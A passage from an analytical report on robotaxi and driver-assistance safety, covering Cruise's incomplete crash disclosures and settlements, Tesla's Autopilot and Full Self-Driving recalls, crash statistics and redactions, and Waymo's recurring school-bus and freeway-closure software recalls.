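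The DMV said it suspended Cruise's permits because the car's behavior raised doubts about whether Cruise vehicles could respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians, and because Cruise's silence had made it harder for the agency to judge that danger. Cruise could still test with a human at the wheel. To regain its permits, it had to explain the cause, prove that its changes worked, and account for the incomplete information it had given.

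The utilities commission, which regulates paid passenger services, accused Cruise of withholding information for 15 days. A Cruise employee had called the commission on October 3 without mentioning the dragging. He said he offered to show the video, but the commission's analyst disputed this. In its written answer on October 19, Cruise said that the car had pulled over but not that it had dragged the pedestrian, although the company attached the full video. The commission also objected to a blog post in which Cruise claimed to have shared information proactively. According to Fortune (2024), the possible fine was $1.5 million and Cruise offered $75,000. The final penalty was much closer to Cruise's offer.

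NHTSA's consent order ran for two years, with an optional third, and required quarterly meetings with the agency, according to ABC News' *NHTSA: Cruise to pay $1.5M penalty after failing to fully report crash involving pedestrian*. The Justice Department's agreement let Cruise avoid prosecution if it cooperated, ran a safety compliance program, and reported on it every year. Cruise's settlement with the injured woman, at least $8 million according to Claims Journal (2024), was several times the total of the fines.

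Vogt and Cruise's other co-founder resigned. In December 2023 nine more people left, including the chief operating officer and the chief legal officer, and Cruise laid off 24 percent of its staff. The layoffs also deprived investigators of some evidence. After losing their jobs, several contractors who had been at the scene and two remote-assistance workers declined interviews or did not answer. One of the remote-assistance workers had earlier described hearing bumps, and the other had seen the car pulling over. In a reconstruction the following May, Fortune (2024) noted that the internal inquiry could not establish exactly what the remote-assistance team saw.

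In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service, and said it would concentrate on driver assistance for private cars. Those reasons are plausible, since GM had already spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. But Cruise had gone more than a year without driverless service while its competitors expanded, so the crash and the suspension probably contributed to the decision.

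### Was the concealment deliberate?

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, weak coordination, hostility toward regulators, and a "myopic focus" on correcting the story that the robotaxi had caused the accident. It found that the evidence so far did not establish that anyone had meant to mislead regulators.

Good evidence supports this reading. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video less than three hours after the briefing, and before filing the first incomplete report. It also answered city officials' questions about the dragging, though it might have expected them to talk to the state. A company planning to hide the event from the DMV would probably have done neither. The team preparing for NHTSA had chosen the full video so that nobody could accuse Cruise of "hiding the ball." Some of the people who briefed officials said they had not known about the dragging.

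But a fixation on the Nissan explains the first hours much better than the following days. Employees realized that regulators had missed the dragging, and some were relieved. One interviewee recalled hearing from a colleague that someone had said "we dodged a bullet" after the DMV meeting. As Quinn Emanuel argued, relief afterward does not prove an intent to deceive beforehand. But anyone who knew that the DMV had missed the dragging could have told it at any time, and Cruise did not send it the video for ten days.

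The evidence that Cruise intended to mislead is strongest for its statements to the press. Senior communications staff knew that the line about a complete stop was wrong, but their team kept using it. The head of communications later wrote that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press." Smith argues that at some point Cruise began to mislead the public intentionally, and that the law firm's conclusions were milder than its own evidence warranted.

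Ten months after the report, Cruise accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The admission is hard to reconcile with the finding on intent.

The two accounts agree about the NHTSA briefing. Prosecutors accepted that employees had tried to show the dragging and that technical problems had prevented it, and their charge concerned the written report. Cruise's summary of Quinn Emanuel's work limited the finding on intent to the oral briefings of October 3, but the law firm had found no established intent to mislead regulators about the accident at all. The admission undermines that broader finding.

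Neither document comes from a neutral party. Quinn Emanuel's clients were Cruise, its holding company and GM. The firm harshly criticized executives, most of whom had left by then, but found no proof of the intent that would have put the company in the most legal danger. Smith also noticed that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but describes none of GM's, even though GM had pushed for the corrected filing. Cruise had to make the admission to avoid a trial, and a company may accept a charge to end a case. The admission also does not identify which employee had the intent.

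On the question of the written report, Cruise's admission still deserves more weight than the law firm's finding, because only the admission went against Cruise's interests. Most likely, Cruise honestly wanted to correct a false story at first, and some of its staff then chose to leave regulators and the public with an incomplete one.

Cruise became far more open after it lost its permit. It waived legal privilege over the report and many of its in-house lawyers' messages, so outsiders can follow its decisions almost minute by minute. The U.S. Department of Justice cited the publication of the findings as one reason it agreed to the settlement. Cruise could have been as open on October 3 by adding one sentence to each briefing.

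## Tesla's driver-assistance and robotaxi crashes

Uber and Cruise each had one crash that put a whole program at risk. According to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026), Tesla has reported nearly 4,000 crashes involving its driver assistance. It has kept selling the systems throughout. The company patches its software, holds drivers responsible and keeps crash details confidential, sometimes all after the same failure.

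Tesla's customers use two systems. Autopilot adjusts the car's speed to traffic and keeps it in its lane with a feature called Autosteer. Full Self-Driving (FSD) also handles turns, traffic lights and city streets. Despite FSD's name, both are Level 2 driver-assistance systems, so the driver must supervise them. Tesla also runs a small robotaxi service, which began in Austin in 2025 and uses software meant to do all the driving.

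### The Autopilot recall

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving Teslas and stationary emergency vehicles. By August 2023 it had reviewed 956 crashes in which someone alleged that Autopilot was in use. It set many aside because another road user was at fault, Autopilot was not fully on, or the evidence was unclear. In the largest remaining group, of 211 crashes, the Tesla had driven into something in its path. Those crashes killed 14 people.

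Many of these drivers had plenty of time to react. In NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), investigators estimated how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard in 109 of the frontal crashes. The estimate was at least five seconds in 59 crashes, including 19 in which it was at least ten. Yet the drivers had satisfied Tesla's checks on their attention. The agency concluded that Autopilot was an industry outlier because it combined weak checks with broad freedom to use the system.

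Tesla filed a recall on December 12, 2023, after seven weeks of meetings with the agency. The recall covered 2,031,220 vehicles, nearly every Tesla on US roads. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), Tesla described the defect as controls that "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse." But it wrote that it did not agree with the agency's analysis and was recalling the cars "in the interest of resolving" the investigation.

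The remedy was a remote patch, which Tesla began sending out around the day it filed. It had five parts:

| Problem | Tesla's change |
|---|---|
| Drivers do not notice that Autosteer has switched off | An optional setting that starts Autopilot with one pull of the stalk, and shuts off steering and cruise control together if the driver overrides the steering |
| Drivers use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs |
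| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot starts | Closer monitoring in the first moments |
| Drivers repeatedly ignore warnings | A one-week suspension from Autopilot after three or five forced shutdowns |
| Drivers overlook the warnings | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y |

None of these changes improved Autopilot's ability to detect obstacles. They were meant to make drivers watch the road, and the defect Tesla had agreed to describe also concerned driver attention. Because the patch needed no parts or garage visits, Tesla could end a two-year investigation cheaply without accepting the agency's reasoning. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, called the recall an attempt to pacify NHTSA that did little to solve Autopilot's problems, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot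 Fix*. A firm can repair a fault that it disputes, so how the cars performed after the recall is a better test than whether Tesla agreed with the agency.

### Whether the recall worked

NHTSA opened a recall query on April 25, 2024. By then it knew of 20 crashes in cars that already had the patch, and these crashes were of the same types as before the patch.

| Type of crash | All cars, August 2022 to August 2023 | Patched cars, December 2023 to April 2024 |
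|---|---|---|
| Car hit something in its path | 68 | 9 |
| Car lost grip on a slippery road | 92 | 6 |
| Driver overrode the steering, apparently by accident | 56 | 5 |
| Total | 216 | 20 |

The count fell from about 17 crashes a month to fewer than five, but the later count was preliminary, the patch reached cars in stages, and the table does not show how far people drove with Autopilot on. NHTSA asked Tesla for that mileage, week by week, with and without the patch, in *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). Tesla sent its first response on July 1, 2024, and requested confidentiality for all of it, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024). Outsiders therefore can't calculate whether the crash rate fell.

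NHTSA had other reasons to doubt the patch. In its tests with the cabin camera covered, the patch did not change how the driver warnings began. The one-pull setting was off by default in cars already on the road, and a driver could change it while driving. NHTSA also wanted to know why Tesla had altered the new checks that follow Autopilot's activation.

Tesla had meanwhile released separate updates to reduce skids on wet roads and high-speed collisions in turn lanes. NHTSA had raised both problems with the company before the recall, and in *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) the agency said it would examine why the recall had not included those updates. They may have been good repairs, but because they were outside the recall, Tesla did not have to call either problem a safety defect.

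NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) reports that 98.8 percent of the recalled vehicles had received the remedy by the end of 2025. This high rate shows the advantage of remote patches, but it measures only installation. NHTSA appears not to have closed the query. CBT News still listed Autopilot among the agency's open investigations in October 2025, and the agency has not published a finding on the remedy since.

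Even a well-designed remedy of this kind may have limited effect. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former NHTSA adviser, told Fortune (2024) that a driver can face the road and still be "a million miles away." Her research suggests that people stop paying attention once a machine takes over the steering, a weakness the NTSB also described after Uber's crash in Tempe.

### Holding the driver responsible

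Tesla has repeatedly said that Autopilot does not make a car self-driving and that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over (Insurance Journal, 2024). The cars also warn drivers who appear inattentive. If a driver ignores clear instructions, Tesla can reasonably argue that the driver caused the crash.

Sometimes independent evidence supports the company. A Model 3 drove into a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode the driver assistance, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. NHTSA was also investigating the crash, according to *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026).

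In another case, a Miami jury only partly accepted Tesla's argument that the driver alone was at fault. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he reached down for his phone. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla blamed McGee partly because his foot on the accelerator had overridden Autopilot's speed control.

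In August 2025 the jury assigned Tesla 33 percent of the fault. It awarded about $43 million in compensation from Tesla and $200 million in punitive damages, according to ifeng's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). The jurors could find both that McGee should have watched the road and that Tesla should have done more to make him watch it.

The two sides also fought over a key electronic record of the crash, which Tesla had said it could not find. An expert working for the plaintiffs recovered data from the car's computer showing that the car had sent the record to Tesla within minutes of the collision. Tesla later located its own copy and denied deliberately hiding it. Whether this was concealment or poor record-keeping, the plaintiffs needed a lawsuit and physical access to the hardware to correct Tesla's account, and most people who crash a Tesla have neither.

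Tesla said after the verdict that it would appeal, PBS reported, and by July 2026 the case was before a federal appeals court. That month the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, which would be about $129 million on ifeng's figures. They argued that excessive awards discourage useful innovation and that the trial court should have applied Florida's cap on punitive damages.

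Their brief became controversial because, about three weeks earlier, a political committee linked to one of Tesla's lobbying firms had given $25,000 to the Florida attorney general's fundraising committee. The firm has many clients, and nobody has shown that the donation was connected to Tesla. In March 2026, a Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems failed in committee. If courts or legislators limit damages awards, Tesla will have less financial reason to prevent foreseeable misuse.

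### The Full Self-Driving investigations

The argument about driver responsibility is weaker when a car makes a mistake that its driver has no time to correct. On October 7, 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation of this problem, covering an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles with FSD. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths.

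The two most common mistakes were driving through red lights, occasionally after stopping for them, and entering lanes of oncoming traffic, sometimes with little warning. Six of the cars that ran red lights crashed into other vehicles. NHTSA is therefore asking whether FSD gives drivers enough time to supervise it, as well as whether they are paying attention.

Several of the red-light incidents occurred at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understood that Tesla had since acted to correct the problem there. This suggests that Tesla can fix a specific fault once someone has located it, but the same fault may remain at other intersections.

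By December 2025 the count had risen to 80 incidents, according to Electrek (2026). NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions that month and asked for answers by January 19. Tesla replied that it had 8,313 records left to check by hand, could process about 300 a day, and was already answering two other large requests. It called the combined burden excessive, Asianet Newsable reported. The explanation is plausible because keyword searches had returned many records unrelated to traffic violations. But Tesla asked for more time again in February and March.

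The latest public filing appears to be NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01*, dated March 20, 2026. At that point, the investigation was still a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage, and had not led to a recall.

A second FSD investigation has gone further. Tesla relies on cameras alone to see the road. In October 2024, NHTSA began studying crashes in glare, dust and other conditions that impair those cameras, and it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on March 18, 2026. If NHTSA finds a safety defect at this stage and Tesla refuses a recall, a panel would consider whether to force one, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode*. The inquiry now covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

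In November 2023, a Tesla using Full Self-Driving (FSD) was involved in a fatal crash. Tesla filed the required crash report on June 27, 2024, and began work the next day on a better way to detect when the cameras cannot see well. The timing may be a coincidence, but it is consistent with the idea that requiring companies to report crashes can prompt them to make repairs.

The repair may also be incomplete. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, by Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes the agency had identified. The agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD alerted drivers to poor visibility only just before impact or not at all.

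When NHTSA opened the new stage, it was examining six more incidents that might be related (NHTSA, 2026). It sent Tesla further questions in July, and in August it gave the company more time for some answers (NHTSA, *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). No recall had resulted by then.

Tesla's publicity makes its warnings to drivers less convincing, and the company can't easily rely on those warnings as a defense while promising customers fewer of them. NHTSA has objected that Tesla's promotion of FSD conflicts with its instruction that drivers stay attentive, according to EnergyCapital HTX's *US safety agency pressures Texas-based Tesla over full self-driving claims, crash concerns*. Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Tesla to ask about public statements that an upcoming update would "reduce the need for driver attention."

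### Tesla's safety statistics

Tesla publishes the average distance its cars travel between crashes, and its figures are higher with Autopilot on than with it off. The company presents this as evidence that Autopilot makes driving safer. Tesla is right that a list of crashes alone can't show whether it does, because the list omits the crashes that Autopilot prevented.

But the figures usually count only crashes that set off an air bag, a seat-belt tensioner or a similar device. Air bags deploy in only 18 percent of police-recorded crashes, according to NHTSA's analysis of 2021 data. The agency also found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's cars had not transmitted to the company, which can happen when a car has no cell signal or the impact damages its antenna.

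These gaps are most serious in comparisons of Tesla's figures with national crash statistics that use a broader definition. They matter less in comparisons of Teslas with Autopilot on and off, because the same counting rule applies to both. But those comparisons can also mislead, because people use Autopilot on different roads from the ones where they drive themselves. Suppose that human drivers and Autopilot both crash once every four million miles on highways and once every million miles in town. If owners used Autopilot only on highways and drove themselves only in town, Autopilot would look four times as safe even though it prevented no crashes.

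Outsiders also can't assume that the official crash reports are complete. In August 2025 NHTSA began auditing late reports from Tesla, which blamed a data collection problem that it said it had fixed (NHTSA, 2025). Seven months later, in the visibility investigation, the agency wrote that limits in how Tesla labeled its data could have led the company to report too few crashes. Both problems make Tesla's reassuring totals harder to rely on, though neither shows that it hid crashes on purpose.

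### What Tesla keeps confidential

In its driver-assistance reports, Tesla withholds all three fields that the Standing General Order lets companies keep confidential, including the crash description. It has redacted the description in 99.9 percent of its reports, according to Lambert, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none.

The public can still see the city, month, time, vehicle, type of road and speed before the crash. Lambert converts the time to the local time zone and looks for a matching death in police records and local news. This can match a report to a crash but can't establish why the crash happened.

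Two Tesla drivers died in October 2025 crashes after their Model 3s stopped on freeways. In Florida, a truck hit a Model 3 that had stopped in a live lane of Interstate 4 at night and knocked it into another truck. In Arizona, a pickup hit the back of a Model 3 that had stopped on a freeway in Mesa. According to Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, Electrek matched the crashes to reports in which Tesla had verified that driver assistance was engaged and gave the car's speed as zero.

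The software may have stopped the cars for no good reason. But the drivers may also have fallen ill or stopped responding, in which case Autopilot can stop the car by design. The redacted descriptions might show which explanation is right. The same uncertainty applies to the three further fatal crashes that Hill and Parkinson identified in November 2026.

Tesla also often keeps its answers to investigators from the public. Its August 2025 response in the visibility case has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Popa reported that Dutch regulators, who approved FSD in April 2026, sealed their safety review at Tesla's request.

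The company has a legitimate commercial reason for some of this. US law protects trade secrets and confidential business information, and Tesla invoked that protection in its *Request for Confidential Treatment*, a letter in another investigation. If rivals could read thousands of crash descriptions alongside the software versions, they might learn which problems Tesla had solved and how quickly. Regulators still receive the full reports, so confidentiality does not stop them from ordering a recall.

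The main objection to Tesla's secrecy about crashes is that competitors disclose the same kind of description and stay in business. Tesla could also describe a crash without revealing how its software works. The secrecy further benefits Tesla by making it harder for injured people to find similar crashes and argue that the company knew of a pattern.

Tesla's practice with robotaxis strengthens the objection. Tesla had released detailed accounts of its robotaxi crashes by July 2026, although it is unclear exactly when it began doing so. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes a filing about a Houston crash in which a remote operator steered a Model Y onto a grassy slope and hit a tree stump at 2 mph. A later report, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, describes a robotaxi in Dallas hitting a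 pothole at about 29 mph with two passengers aboard.

Lambert found that the driver-assistance descriptions were still redacted that September. Tesla might reply that thousands of reports from customers' cars give rivals much more to analyze than a few robotaxi reports do. That could justify withholding the software versions, but it is a weak reason to withhold nearly every account of what happened.

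Tesla's openness about robotaxis also has limits. In September 2026 NHTSA asked Tesla 21 questions about how it had certified that the Cybercab, a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, meets federal safety standards. Tesla answered by the extended deadline of October 30, but *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version is one sentence declaring the whole file confidential.

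## Waymo's repeated software recalls

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, tells the public much more about its software failures than Tesla does about Autopilot. In its recall notices, Waymo explains the fault, dates the first known incident and lists the internal meetings that led to the decision to recall. But its cars kept passing stopped school buses and entering closed freeway lanes after the company reported installing a fix for each problem in every affected car.

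Waymo's early recalls were small. In February 2024 it recalled the software in 444 cars after two of them hit the same pickup in Phoenix, minutes apart, while a tow truck was pulling it at an odd angle. That June it recalled 672 cars after one drove into a utility pole in an alley. In May 2025 it recalled 1,212 because of low-speed collisions with gates and chains, more than four months after it had finished updating the cars' software. Waymo owns its cars, so it can patch the whole fleet remotely without writing to owners or waiting for them to act.

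### The school-bus defect

In the fall of 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. The bus had its stop arm out and its lights flashing, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 in response to media reports, according to its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). In Austin, cameras on the school district's buses recorded more cases. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) describes one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

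Waymo explained the cause in its recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software is designed to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including city buses and school buses. A release dated August 20, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved on to clear the path. Moving makes sense when a city bus needs to pull out, but a school bus with its lights flashing is stopped and doesn't need a clear path.

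Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case on September 22. Engineers identified the fault in October, and on October 30 a safety committee ordered a patch outside the normal release schedule. Waymo installed it in all affected cars between November 5 and November 17, finishing eight weeks after the first case.

Waymo fixed the software without waiting for a recall. On November 24, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo whether it would file a recall for the fix and whether it had stopped driving during school pick-up and drop-off times, as the Austin district had requested. Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on December 2, the day before NHTSA sent its formal questions in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The recall notice, dated December 10, covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo might not have filed it if NHTSA hadn't been asking questions.

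Waymo presented the decision as a sign of its high standards. It also said that the November updates had "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*), which is a weaker claim than saying the problem was gone. CBT News reported that the company also refused the Austin district's request and did not explain why in its public statement. A pause during those hours would have protected children whether or not the patch worked.

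### What happened after the patch

*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the Austin district had counted 24 violations by January 2026, up from 19 in November. The NTSB is investigating these incidents and has published a preliminary account of one, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

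At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. The car then sent Waymo's remote-assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No," and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally.

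The November patch may have worked that morning, since the car stayed where it was until a remote assistant gave it the wrong answer. But the students faced the same danger whether or not the patch worked. Waymo had corrected the software's priorities, and the January incident exposed a weakness in its remote assistance that the company had not mentioned in the recall notice. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

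On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. It had found "a large number of reported incidents," most of which happened after November 17, 2025, the date Waymo said the patch was complete. The agency will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. As with Tesla's Autopilot query, opening it does not mean the agency has found that the remedy failed.

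Waymo answered that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had "received no citations since March," Bot Mutiny reported. This is encouraging, because Austin's district was looking for violations and had cameras to record them. But schools are closed for much of the summer, and citations miss some incidents because someone has to record and report the car before the police can issue a ticket. Education Week (2026) reported that the Austin and Atlanta districts had sent violations to the police, while the Los Angeles district had no documented incidents. Waymo cars may have committed fewer violations in Los Angeles, or fewer people may have been checking.

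Waymo's answer is also consistent with the November patch having failed. If the violations continued until March and then stopped, a later change probably fixed the problem.

### What a count without miles can show

NHTSA found that most of the incidents came after the patch, which shows that the problem continued. But the periods before and after the patch differ too much in length for this to show that the problem got worse, or even that the patch was useless. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before Waymo finished the patch, while the later period lasted almost a year, including about nine months of school.

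Suppose that Waymo cars illegally passed ten buses a month in the two months before the patch and four a month in the nine school months after it. Then 36 of the 56 incidents, almost two-thirds, would have come after the patch, even though the monthly rate had fallen by 60 percent.

The fleet was growing too, so the same fault rate would have produced more incidents. And once the first videos appeared, school districts had more reason to review their footage and report what they found. On the other hand, the real figures might show no improvement. NHTSA kept the total number of incidents confidential, so outsiders can't calculate a monthly rate.

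Miles driven would help, but they are a crude measure for this fault. According to a paper from the California State Assembly, Waymo's cars drove 61.5 million miles over a period that began in 2023, and they would have covered most of those miles without encountering a stopped school bus. A better measure would be the share of encounters with a stopped school bus in which the car passed illegally, before and after each software change. Waymo has at least some of this information, because its recall notice says that engineers found the fault while analyzing "increased rates of events" in which cars passed buses.

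Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers can't show whether the company removed the particular defect it promised to remove in its recall. Waymo's safety board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses before it decided on the recall, and the five other vehicles on East Oltorf Street suggest that it happens often. A Waymo car might be safer than a typical driver near a school bus and still have the defect.

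### The construction-zone defect

Waymo's freeway problems followed a similar course in 2026.

| Date | What happened | What Waymo did |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars pass ramp-closure signs and enter planned construction zones | Restricts freeway driving until it has better ways to recognize and respond to closures |
| May 18 | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricts freeway driving again the next day |
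| June 8 | | Decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| June 16 to 29 | | Installs the remedy, and resumes freeway driving on June 25 |
| November 5 | Three cars enter a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California | |
| November 6 | A car tries to pass police who are slowing traffic on Interstate 280 | |
| November 11 | The California DMV bars driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways | Later pauses freeway rides in every city that had them |
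| November 19 | | Files two more recalls |

Waymo acted quickly in the spring. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company's own safety committee imposed both sets of restrictions. SFist (2026) noted that the second set ended freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami just before a holiday weekend, when many people would have wanted a ride to the airport.

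According to the notice, the incidents happened because the software sometimes failed to recognize a construction zone and sometimes prioritized avoiding another freeway hazard over staying out of the zone. Waymo had no finished remedy when it filed the recall in June. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) lists the freeway restriction as a temporary measure.

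Waymo described the finished remedy in an amended notice on July 2. The updated software was better at recognizing construction zones, gave them a higher priority, and slowed the car if it might already be in one. The company also improved its tracking of planned closures and made remote staff better able to help a car that had entered one. According to NHTSA's copy of the notice, every car capable of driverless operation had the new software by June 29.

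The three cars near Burlingame therefore entered a closed part of the freeway more than four months after Waymo reported that the remedy was complete. The next day, a Waymo car tried to get past a California Highway Patrol traffic break, in which officers hold back the traffic behind them. Video showed an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

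The DMV concluded that Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the new incidents had followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo called the incidents "largely isolated" and pointed out that nobody had been hurt near Burlingame. The lack of injuries there is relevant, but "largely isolated" is a reframing that is hard to accept after Waymo itself reported 13 events in the spring.

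California's order applies only within the state, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Rides on ordinary streets continued.

The DMV's order also required Waymo to prove that its corrective action worked before driverless cars could return to the freeway. In a federal recall, any check by NHTSA usually comes after the remedy is in use. The DMV's approach is slower for the company, but it can catch a failed patch before road workers are exposed to it.

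### Remedies that were still unfinished

Waymo filed two recalls on November 19, days after the DMV's restriction became public. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that one concerned closed freeway lanes and the other, places where people direct traffic by hand. In the second case, cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that the recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles.

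The closed-lane recall had no final remedy when Waymo filed it. Hale (2026) writes in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* that the notice reported 11 entries into closed lanes and that Waymo was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime. Waymo had already sent out an update for the hand-signal problem, according to one report cited in The Machine Record.

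The closed-lane recall overlaps with the June recall, since both concern cars entering parts of a freeway where they shouldn't be. Waymo attributed the new problem to unusual circumstances, so the cause may be different. But the June remedy either failed or was too narrow to keep the cars out of closed lanes.

A recall over flooded roads also began without a final remedy. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car detected a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, slowed and drove into it. Waymo filed the recall in May, after limiting where its cars could drive in bad weather and updating their maps. In its acknowledgment letter, NHTSA marked the recall "Remedy Not Supplied" and told Waymo to describe the permanent remedy in an amended notice. About two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded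 areas.

Temporary limits like these can be safer than a hurried patch, but the danger remains if the company lifts them too early or applies them in the wrong places.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, also files recalls readily. It recalled 270 vehicles in May 2025 after an empty robotaxi collided with a car in Las Vegas, and 332 that December because some had crossed the center line near intersections. It filed another recall, over smoke, in July 2026. Zoox has a much smaller fleet than Waymo, so its cars encounter rare situations less often. A few months without incident after a patch are therefore weaker evidence that the patch worked at Zoox than at Waymo.

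### Are frequent recalls a good sign?

Waymo says its driverless cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer crashes that cause injuries than human-driven vehicles, Potter reported. If those figures are roughly right, taking the whole fleet off the road over the school-bus fault could cause more injuries than it prevented, because people would make many of the same trips in human-driven cars.

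But an average over all of Waymo's driving can't show whether a particular remedy worked. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or the closed-lane fault, so neither has affected its crash figures. Both were still dangerous because they brought cars close to children or road workers. A company with an excellent crash record can still have a fault like this, which might cause no harm for years and then kill someone.

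Some people find the recalls reassuring. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* raises the possibility that repeated recalls show a commitment to improvement as well as the technology's pitfalls. This is a reasonable view because, as with crash reports, a high count may reflect careful monitoring and honest reporting rather than worse cars. If regulators and customers punished every recall, companies would have a reason to patch their software without announcing it.

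The argument is strongest on how Waymo finds and discloses faults. Waymo's monitoring caught the first school-bus case, and the company restricted freeway driving the day after the Bay Area incidents. It was also quick to report a much worse event on January 23, 2026, when one of its cars struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NHTSA, Waymo told the agency that same day and filed the required crash report five days later. Cruise, by contrast, left the most important fact out of its first two written reports.

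The number of recalls is weaker evidence of a commitment to safety than decisions that require larger sacrifices, because a software recall demands little of Waymo, and the company had often installed the patch before filing. Its record on those harder decisions is mixed. Waymo gave up freeway rides in cities where California's order did not apply, although continuing them after a regulator had called them an imminent hazard would have been a serious legal and political risk. In Austin, it refused to stop driving near schools for a few hours a day.

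The argument that Waymo's many recalls reflect good monitoring is weakest when the same behavior returns after a remedy. NHTSA is investigating whether one remedy was adequate, and California found that Waymo's earlier corrections had not kept its cars out of construction zones. Waymo's openness made these failures easier to see but did not prevent them. The argument would mostly hold if Waymo had recalled its cars for eight unrelated faults and none had come back.

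Better remedies will matter more as Waymo's fleet grows. In October 2026, Claims Journal carried reports that Waymo planned to expand its fleet to 20,000 cars, more than four times the number in the November recalls. At that size, if each car drove as much as it does now under similar conditions, a patch that cut incidents per mile by three-quarters would still leave slightly more incidents in total than before.

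## Drones from GoPro, DJI and Amazon

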